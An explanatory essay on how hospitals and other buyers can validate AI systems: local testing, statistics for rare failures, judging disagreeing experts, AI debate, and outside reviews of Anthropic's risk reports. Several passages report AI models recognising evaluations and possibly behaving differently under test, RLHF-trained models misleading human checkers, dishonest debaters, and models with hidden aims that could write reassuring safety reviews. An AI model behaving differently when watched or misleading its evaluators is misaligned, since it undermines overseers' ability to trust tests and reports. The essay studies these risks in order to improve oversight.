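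Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds, so that staff don't get the same warning repeatedly. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, and they recommend some form of muting. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alarms that would have come just in time. Muting may still be worthwhile for the staff's sake, but the hospital needs to test the alarm with the mute it intends to use.

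The two studies also defined sepsis slightly differently. Both used Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ trouble as well as a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues measured organ trouble with a full score that uses laboratory results, while Tuttle and colleagues used a quick version that relies on bedside signs. Both studies counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If a hospital missed a case entirely, it would record the patient as not having sepsis, and a correct alarm would count as a false one. Only a clinician who rereads some of the records can find such cases.

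The Tufts results also show that a subgroup check can find failures that comparing AUROCs alone would miss. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, as good as in any other age group, but the alarm caught only 19 of 54 cases (35%), compared with 67% in patients over 69. The model ranked young patients well but gave them low scores, so few crossed the threshold that applied to everyone.

Differences between racial groups were harder to judge. The alarm caught 63% of cases among white patients and 60% among Black patients. But there were only 77 cases among Black patients, so their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 70%. Eleven weeks at three hospitals were therefore not enough to rule out a sizeable gap. A committee without a statistician might miss this and record that the alarm is fair because the two percentages are close.

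### What a clean record can prove

Local testing works best for things that happen often. For rare failures there is a simple rule, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

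(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails in 1% of cases would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in twenty, so 300 cases without a failure do not rule out a 1% failure rate. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The committee should count only deteriorating patients as cases, because the alarm can't miss anyone else. Suppose the vendor reports that the ward alarm monitored 300 patients and missed nobody. If 2% of patients deteriorate, only six of the 300 count. The short formula is too rough for such a small number, but the exact one gives an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate. An alarm that misses more than a third of deteriorating patients could therefore have produced the vendor's clean record. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 300 deteriorating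 patients without a miss, which at that rate of deterioration means about 15,000 stays.

A hospital with 10,000 ward stays a year could collect that many in 18 months. But it would find some misses long before then, since real alarms miss far more than 1%, and it could estimate the rate from those. The rule is more useful for faults that should almost never happen, such as the alarm failing to score a patient at all. After 3,000 stays without such a fault, the hospital can be fairly sure that the fault affects fewer than one stay in 1,000.

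The same arithmetic is discouraging for a utility. A utility might use a tool that recommends how to switch power lines, and accept at most one regional blackout caused by the tool in 30 years. To show by observation that the tool meets this limit, the utility would have to run it for 90 years without such a blackout. After one clean year, the upper bound is still three blackouts a year. Ten utilities could pool their records and finish in nine years, but only if they had similar grids and did not all face the same heat wave, since the rule assumes independent cases.

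Shadow mode is also less informative for a control tool than for an alarm. A silent alarm does not affect what happens to the patient, so the hospital can compare its score with the outcome. If a silent control tool would have opened a line that the human operator kept closed, nobody learns what opening it would have done. The utility has to replay the event in a simulator, which can run thousands of storms in a week, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Grid engineers are well qualified to identify where the simulator is wrong. They can also count more common warning signs, such as recommendations that would overload a line. A tool that often makes such recommendations in its first month is clearly unfit, so a short trial can justify rejecting it, although no trial of practical length can justify trusting it with the grid.

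### Small sites, drift and updates

A small hospital has a milder version of the utility's problem. With 2,000 ward stays a year, it sees about 40 patients deteriorate. If the alarm catches 36 of them, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%, which means the alarm could be missing as few as one deteriorating patient in 25 or nearly one in four.

A small hospital would find out about the workload much sooner than about missed patients. At the false-alarm rate from the thousand-patient example, the alarm would sound four to five times a week, and a month in shadow mode would be enough to show that. So the hospital can check by itself whether its nurses could cope, but it needs other hospitals' data to judge how many patients the alarm misses.

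A test also goes out of date, because a model's performance can drift as hospitals open new units, change laboratories and admit different patients. Once the alarm is live, its effects on treatment also distort the measurements, and Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*, a 2023 article by Ben Van Calster and colleagues, makes the general point that no test validates a model permanently.

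Vendor updates are a more abrupt change. A clean record applies only to the version that was tested, so n in the formula goes back to zero after an update. When the four health systems adopted Epic's second version, they kept the first running silently so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. A cautious hospital could instead run the new version silently until it has passed the test. That requires a contract that obliges the vendor to announce updates and lets the hospital delay them. If the vendor tunes the model on local records, the test has to use other patients.

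In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version, according to Wong and colleagues. The good results from 2026 do not apply to them.

### Systems that may recognise a test

Epic's model calculates the same score from the same data whether or not anyone is checking. Operators cannot assume this consistency in the general-purpose models that hospitals use to draft letters or that a utility might use to plan maintenance. Some of those models detect signs in their instructions and documents that a task is artificial, and they may respond differently as a result.

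The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an extreme case in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). When it tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 96% figure does not show that considering this possibility made the model behave better. But if a model can tell tests from real work, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work, and the 3/n rule fails because the test cases are no longer a fair sample.

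An operator has an advantage over a laboratory because it can test the model on real work, which makes the test harder for the model to detect. A hospital that runs a letter-writing model in shadow mode gives it real referrals, with the usual misspellings and missing pages, and nothing in them has to reveal that the letters won't be sent. Invented patients with names like "Test Patient 4" would reveal the test. The advantage shrinks when the model can take actions, such as ordering a part or changing a setting, because shadow mode has to block those actions and the model may be able to detect the block.

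*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on 25 expert interviews, lists monitoring during use and investigation of incidents alongside audits before deployment. For an operator of a general-purpose model, monitoring may deserve most of the budget because it covers the conditions in which behaviour matters, but it cannot catch a rare failure before it happens.

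### Help from outside

A hospital's existing staff can do most of the steps in local validation. Statistical expertise is scarcer, but hospitals can share it in several ways.

Epic, which sells patient record software, has released a free tool called seismometer that a hospital can run on its own records to see how a model performs at different thresholds and in different groups of patients. The tool removes most of the programming, but the hospital still has to choose the outcome and the pass mark. A vendor that supplies both the model and the test also has an interest in the default settings, and the Tufts results show how much measured performance can depend on the unit of counting.

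Hospitals can also work together, as four health systems did in the 2026 evaluation of Epic's model. They agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method, then each analysed its own patients and shared only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals could do the same with a single statistician, who would write the analysis once and send it to all of them. The Health AI Partnership, which Duke Health helped to found, already advises hospitals and community clinics on adopting AI. However, all four systems in the Epic study had researchers on site, so the study does not show that a hospital without any could run the analysis correctly.

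*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Nigam Shah and colleagues, proposes a national network of laboratories that would do the testing for everyone. A laboratory with records from many hospitals could measure rare misses and small subgroups that no single hospital can. Its report would be a good reason to begin a local test but a poor substitute for one, because it would be less useful for setting thresholds. If a laboratory had tested Epic's model on patients like MetroHealth's, it would have told Michigan to expect an AUROC of 0.92 and to set the threshold at 35, and both numbers would have been wrong there.

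The newest plan concerns how AI devices perform after purchase. ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August. In November its president, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, so it is too early to say how a small hospital will benefit.

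ECRI's reporting network would collect incidents that somebody noticed. It could reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise as a pattern, but it could not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many cases went well or how many failures went unnoticed. The other part of ECRI's work, measuring performance across hospitals, could supply that rate if ECRI and the FDA can get comparable data.

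Schabacker's advice to buyers is useful in the meantime and requires no machine-learning expertise. He suggests asking who else uses the device and whether their setting is comparable. He doubts that having a clinician glance at each result means much unless the hospital checks how often those glances catch an error. He also wants hospitals to decide before they start who has the authority to intervene, so that a night manager knows, for example, whether she may switch off a sepsis alarm that begins to misfire.

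### Medicare's records on six vendors

WISeR, the Medicare coverage pilot described earlier, shows what a buyer can learn by keeping records. It began on January 1, 2026. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, decided that vendors should answer a request within 72 hours, a target anyone can understand. CMS also had several sources of information besides the vendors. According to EFF, the digital-rights group whose lawsuit produced the records, these include regular reports from the regional contractors that process Medicare claims, with counts of requests and late decisions, and survey answers from medical providers about one of the vendors.

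CMS noticed problems within weeks. On February 6 it told Genzeon, the vendor for New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer in Ohio, which had missed an extended deadline for its web portal. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* also reports that Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed a hurried start and said the faults had not affected clinical reviews.

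A shadow period might have exposed much of this before any patient had to wait. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it would start with software it had not fully tested. EFF reports that the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS would not postpone the start. Any approval rate for Ohio from that period would therefore have reflected the automatic approvals rather than the AI's performance.

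CMS also faced the problem of what to count. It told members of Congress that decisions took between one day and about three days. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), lawmakers objected that this seemed to cover only the vendor's decision time, not the wait until the doctor heard back. Genzeon's unsent letters show how much the two could differ. Hanson describes an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

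The records are much weaker evidence of whether the decisions were right. Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". But a high denial rate could mean either that the AI was wrong or that doctors had been requesting many treatments that Medicare should not cover, the problem CMS set up the pilot to find. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. EFF, a critic that went to court over the program, reads the same records more harshly. CMS could get closer to an answer by having independent doctors review a random sample of a few hundred denials from each vendor without seeing the original decision.

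Besides keeping good records, an operator needs a way to penalize the vendor for poor results. The vendors earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment, and EFF found that a low quality score reduces their payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that increased its earnings by a fifth through extra denials would still earn more than before, even after the largest cut, unless patients won enough appeals, since vendors get nothing for a denial that is overturned. A hospital that writes its own contract can avoid this by tying payment to the pass mark and keeping the right to switch the system off.

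## Can a novice choose between experts, or judge with an AI's help?

A trial on the wards takes months and may never be conclusive about the rarest failures. In the meantime, the hospital's committee may hear from experts who disagree. Suppose the vendor's chief scientist says the ward alarm catches 90% of deteriorating patients. A data scientist at a nearby university writes that the true figure is about 70%, and that the vendor's figure is inflated because the developer included hospital stays by the same patients in both the training and the test data. Both have doctorates, and nobody on the committee can repeat either analysis.

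The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that novices cannot avoid relying on reasons they do not have, and he called this kind of trust blind. He pointed to a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If physicists have to trust one another like this, a hospital lawyer can hardly expect to avoid it.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a novice's trust in experts need not be blind. A novice may lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have good grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. A novice who must choose between two rival experts, without time to become an expert, can look at five things: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of them (including whoever awarded their credentials), each expert's interests, and each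 expert's track record.

### The vendor and the critic

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it (for example, "the model memorised returning patients") and exoteric if a novice can (for example, "the report does not explain how the developer divided the data"). Expert arguments consist mostly of esoteric statements, so the committee can rarely follow one from start to finish and accept its conclusion on the merits.

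The committee can still learn something from how the experts argue. If the critic can answer each of the vendor's points and the vendor can't answer the critic's, the critic probably knows more, even though the committee can't judge the answers. Here the critic asks whether the same patient could appear in both sets of data, and the vendor replies that none of the 40,000 test stays was in the training data. The reply is true, but a lawyer would notice that it answers a different question. Goldman is warier of speed and polish, since well-coached witnesses have both. A sales team that has given the same talk many times also has both.

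The vendor may then say that two hundred hospitals already use the alarm. Whether that should impress anyone depends on how those hospitals decided. Let X mean that a respected teaching hospital adopted the alarm, and Y that a second hospital did. The two adoptions together multiply the odds that the alarm is sound by

[P(X given sound) ÷ P(X given unsound)] × [P(Y given X and sound) ÷ P(Y given X and unsound)]

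Suppose the teaching hospital adopts 80% of sound alarms and 20% of unsound ones, so that its adoption alone multiplies the odds by 4. The second hospital's adoption may add a lot or nothing:

| How the second hospital decides | Adopts after the first, if sound | Adopts after the first, if unsound | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Copies seven times in ten, whatever the truth | 70% | 70% | 4 |
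| Copies, but sometimes spots a fault | 70% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Runs its own equally good test | 80% | 20% | 16 |

A hospital that usually copies other hospitals' decisions to use an alarm, but sometimes declines, adds no evidence about the alarm either, unless it declines more often when the alarm is unsound. Hundreds of American hospitals activated Epic's weak first sepsis alarm, many probably because it came with their medical-records software.

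The philosopher John Pollock suggested that novices should treat experts as independent unless they have reason not to. Goldman rejects this because people in one field so often learn from the same few colleagues. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that a follower's agreement is always worthless. For instance, if a hospital chooses carefully whom to copy, its choice is some evidence that the hospital it copies is worth following. The committee can find out how carefully the hospitals chose by asking three or four of the two hundred what they tested before they bought.

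Credentials are more useful for ruling out pretenders than for choosing between two qualified experts. They can also be common in a field with little proven skill, and Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions as an example. AI auditing is too new for its credentials to have much of a track record. A certificate is also a third party's appraisal, but the vendor usually pays for it. The committee might do better to ask a university statistics department which of the two experts has the stronger case on this one point. That would take a statistician about an hour.

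An expert's interests are among the easiest things for a novice to discover. Goldman describes an analysis of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look like good value. Even so, a favourable report from a vendor is weaker evidence than the same report from someone with nothing to sell, and an unfavourable report from a vendor deserves close attention because it is unusual. Critics need the same scrutiny, since a data scientist who criticises the vendor's alarm may be developing a rival one. The hardest bias to spot is one that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate how well their methods work, and then the vendor and the critic could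 both be too optimistic.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which expert to trust, although judging who has been right seems to require knowledge that novices lack. He answers that a statement can change from esoteric, meaning only experts can judge it, to exoteric, meaning novices can too. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

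The claim about the alarm can change in the same way within weeks. The committee can ask both experts to write down how many of the next 20 deteriorating patients the alarm will catch in shadow mode. The vendor's claim implies 18 and the critic's implies 14. If the alarm catches 14, that result is about 22 times as likely under the critic's figure as under the vendor's:

(0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶) ÷ (0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶) ≈ 22

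If the system catches 18 of the 20 cases, that result is about ten times as likely under the vendor's figure as under the other expert's. A result of 16 would barely favor either figure. A hospital with 10,000 ward stays a year, 2% of which involve a deterioration, would see 20 cases in about five weeks. Choosing between two stated numbers takes far fewer patients than measuring the rate precisely, so a disagreement between experts can make a local test smaller. The test helps only if both experts commit to their figures in advance, and the vendor may well refuse.

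A utility can't settle an argument about regional blackouts this way. But it could ask the experts to predict something more common, such as how often a control tool will recommend overloading a line next month, and then give more weight to the more accurate expert's view on blackouts.

### Fields where success is hard to see

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful about novices. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that ordinary people with access to the web can judge scientific testimony using public criteria. They can check whether someone is trained in the relevant speciality, has a conflict of interest or a history of misleading people, submits work to peer review, and responds to refutations instead of repeating the same claim. They can also check whether the field has reached a consensus. Her main example was climate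 change.

Some of these checks would work well for the alarm. A lawyer can find out whether the vendor has ever publicly answered the critic or has just kept printing "90%". But there is no consensus on the alarm to look up. Climate science has thousands of papers and large bodies that summarise them, while a new version of a commercial alarm may have one study, with the vendor's staff among its authors.

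C. Thi Nguyen questioned the approach more deeply in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020). He argued that in some fields anyone can see who is competent, because the engine starts or the bridge stays up. In others, such as ethics and art, which he called cognitive islands, it takes expertise to recognise expertise. A novice in such a field uses poor judgement to pick advisers, learns from them, and may become worse at choosing the next ones. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes, as its title suggests, giving up the search for a general solution.

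People without expertise can check claims about the ward alarm against outcomes, since patients either deteriorate or they don't. It is close to impossible for them to check claims that a general-purpose model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on that kind of test. Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting such catastrophes, and experts who predicted that none would happen have so far been no more accurate than someone who assumed the same without thinking about it. People who rely on these claims therefore have to judge experts by their arguments, agreement with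 other experts, credentials and interests, all of which Goldman trusted less than track records.

### Judges as novices

For decades, American judges have had to decide, as novices, which scientific experts a jury may hear. As Goldman recounts, the governing test from 1923 to 1993 was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the Supreme Court told judges to consider several questions, none of them decisive: whether anyone can test the theory and potentially show it to be false, whether it has been through peer review, what its error rate is, and whether other experts accept it.

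Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening evidence, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof), and 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the old test, which requires the least scientific knowledge to apply.

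Someone who can't define a term over the telephone might still decide well with briefs from both sides and a week to think. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested decisions more directly in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), asking Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a planted flaw, such as the lack of a control group. The judges were about as likely to admit the flawed studies as the sound one. Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera reported in 2019 that judges, lawyers and mock jurors were still insensitive to differences in the quality of psychological evidence.

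Training can help, depending on what people learn. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested American graduate students at different stages of their courses. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved how students reasoned about statistics and research methods in everyday problems. Legal training improved their grasp of "if... then" logic but had no such effect on statistics. On a hospital committee, the physicians may therefore be better able to ask whether a comparison was fair, while the lawyer may be better able to notice that a conclusion does not follow.

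Later work with officials is also encouraging. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021), Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen randomly assigned Pakistani officials to training in how to tell cause from correlation. The trained officials became more willing to pay for experimental evidence and to act on it. That willingness is useful in a regulator, but finding the flaw in a study presented as an experiment takes a somewhat different skill.

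Jury research has also directly tested whether hearing a critic helps. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Lora Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a trial transcript, varying the quality of the defence expert's research and whether an opposing expert criticised it. The critic made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert whether the research was good or bad, but no better at telling which it was. Suppose a committee normally accepts 80% of sound alarms and 50% of unsound ones. If hearing a critic cuts these figures to 60% and 30%, the committee accepts fewer unsound alarms but rejects more sound ones, and is no better at telling them apart.

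People who rely on the evidence later may then assume that somebody has done the screening. Nicholas Schweitzer and Michael Saks found in *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009) that people were more persuaded by expert evidence when they encountered it in a trial, apparently because they assumed a judge had reviewed its quality. A ward nurse could make the same assumption about any alarm that has gone through the committee.

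Hospital committees have some advantages over courts. A committee can wait five weeks to see whose prediction comes true, while a judge cannot postpone a trial to do so. It can also look up an expert's record, which Goldman notes jurors have no chance to do. But in court the losing side has a strong reason to find and pay a critic, and in most hospital purchases nobody has such a reason.

### A review that agreed for other reasons

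If no critic has come forward, the reader can look for a reviewer to whom the developer gave access. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues in one section that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

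Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

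The reason a reviewer agrees with a verdict matters to anyone who plans to keep relying on it. A doctor might agree with a colleague that a patient will recover, but only because the illness is mild, not because the treatment works. The family would be right to feel relieved, and right to ask for another opinion if the patient got worse. Likewise, METR's agreement gives little reason for confidence in a more capable model with the same safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed a discussion of the review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is fair, but someone who read only that would not learn that the verdict may not hold for later models.

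The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, however careful or skilled they were.

METR has combined agreement with criticism several times. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered an earlier report's argument about models that automate research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the corresponding part of the August report.

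| Anthropic report and subject | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low | The report did not adequately support that conclusion |
| August 2026, misalignment | Agreed that the risk was probably low | The report was far from adequate for ruling misalignment out |
| August 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was low | The models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

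Unlike the company's own report, these reviews give a lay reader reasons to think that somebody competent examined the case for low risk, though in Goldman's terms the reader still lacks the reasons for believing that the risk is low. The reader also learns which parts of the argument the reviewers relied on and which they did not, and can ask about those parts next time.

The value of such a review depends on the reviewers' access and independence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. For its review of an earlier report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

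Giving evaluators more access can mean that less of the evidence reaches the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help rival developers. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much of the verdict they must take on trust, which the redactions alone would not. Cotra argues that a field cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and this case illustrates the difficulty because other experts cannot check the redacted evidence for mistakes.

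Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR's October review, published a month after this criticism, is some evidence against the harshest version of it, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". But a finding that the risk was high would have been harder for Anthropic to accept, and outsiders can't know whether METR would have published one over the company's objections.

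None of this is evidence about whether a Claude model writes accurate discharge letters. METR's agreement concerns a different property, so a hospital could not use it as evidence that the letters are accurate.

### Two AI systems argue, and a person judges

Expert reviewers are scarce, so researchers have tried to give novices AI critics instead. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side would usually win even if the judge knew much less than the debaters.

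The usual experiment imitates the gap in knowledge by letting two debaters read a short story that the judge cannot. The judge sees a question about the story with two possible answers, and each debater defends one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used this set-up with language models as debaters. They could quote from the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Weaker AI models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%. If the human judges were equally accurate whichever answer was right, they accepted 88% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.76.

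In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with advice from a single expert, rather than with no help, with people as the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a conversation with a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but more skilled single advisers misled them more. If that pattern holds, a hospital will gain more from adding an opposing adviser as AI advisers improve.

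*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, used claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. Debate between two AI advisers again beat a single adviser, this time by about 10% in accuracy. The benefit was 15% for people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 5% for sceptics. This suggests that a committee that already favours an alarm might gain less from a debate than an open-minded one, although a preference for a product is probably easier to change than a belief about vaccines.

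Other experiments have had less success. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments for both answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments did not help, even with a round of rebuttals. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. They did clearly better with debate than alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On other tasks, the comparison with judging alone gave mixed results.

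That condition is important for a hospital, because an AI that has only the vendor's documents has no more information about the test data than the committee could read for itself. It can usefully point out that the report omits whether the developer divided the data by patient, but it cannot quote the line of code that shows the leak because it does not have the vendor's code.

Debate can also fail when arguments are long. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate Update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest opponent knew it contained an error but could not find it. The judge then had no reason to side with the honest debater. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a new form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided that the honest argument does not depend on very small differences in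 probability. An error could be similarly hard to find in a safety case with hundreds of parts.

### One AI adviser

Someone on the committee will probably paste the vendor's report into a single AI model and ask whether it looks sound. The model may well give a good answer, but people struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models in a standard way, by rewarding answers that evaluators liked, and then gave people a few minutes per question to check the models' work. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about stories and by 18 on programming tasks, though nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. A committee with an hour for a sixty-page report is under similar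 time pressure, so such training might also lead it to accept more false claims.

AI appears to persuade people largely by giving them facts and figures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could change the political opinions of almost 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when their replies were full of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. People may take a statistic as a sign of careful work without asking where it came from. A committee can protect itself a little by ignoring any number from an AI adviser until somebody has found it in the vendor's document or another named source.

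Explanations protect people less than they seem to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation is easy to understand, whether it helps people reach their goal, and whether it matches how the model arrived at its answer. A clear and convincing explanation can still misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), hospital clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and pictures showing which parts of an X-ray the model had used did not reliably undo the harm.

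AI models' opinions, like those of the copying hospitals, are not fully independent, which limits the value of asking a second or third model. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, they would match by chance about a third of the time. Three assistants that all approve the alarm's safety case may therefore provide little more evidence than one, especially if they come from the same company.

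### When both sides want a yes

Every debate experiment described here had an answer key, a question with one right answer, and two debaters with opposite goals. A hospital that buys an alarm may have none of these, and whether the alarm is "acceptably safe" is partly a judgement about how much risk to take. The researchers tested judges on stories, exam-style questions and public controversies, but not on a real safety case, verification report or model card with a planted flaw. So nobody knows whether the 88% figure would fall to 80% or 55% on the documents operators receive.

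The assumption that the two sides are opponents may be the most fragile. The vendor wants a sale, the department that asked for the alarm wants to start using it, and a consultant may hope for more work from either of them. On the Nimrod, a shared belief that the aircraft was safe undermined all three organisations' checks. An AI reviewer can have the same weakness if the developer supplies it. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review is weak evidence about hidden misalignment, because a model with hidden aims might also write a reassuring review.

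Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give several dozen hospital committees the same set of safety cases, some sound and some with a known flaw such as the leaked data. Some committees would get an AI adviser told to help the purchase go through, some would get two AI advisers, one told to help it through and one told to oppose it, and some would get no adviser. Researchers would need to compare the shares of sound and unsound cases that each group accepted, because a fall in approvals alone might only mean that the opposing adviser had made committees more suspicious of every case.

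Until someone runs that experiment, a committee that wants to use AI can at least create the opposition itself. It can choose a model from a company with no stake in the sale, instruct it to argue for refusal, and require a page number for every criticism. The model will find something to criticize in any alarm, including a good one, so the length of the list isn't evidence of the alarm's quality. The committee can send the list to the vendor and see which points the vendor answers in a way that someone can check. For example, the vendor should be able to answer yes or no when asked whether any patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

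## Which designs let outsiders check a claim?

Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it, and a developer can design a claim to take advantage of that. For example, if the vendor of the ward alarm says that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data, a clerk with the two lists of patient numbers can confirm it in minutes, although the alarm may have taken years to build.

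Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take half an hour, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 works. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Another model then took 17 hours to write a version in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. An outsider can run that check without trusting OpenAI or following the mathematics.

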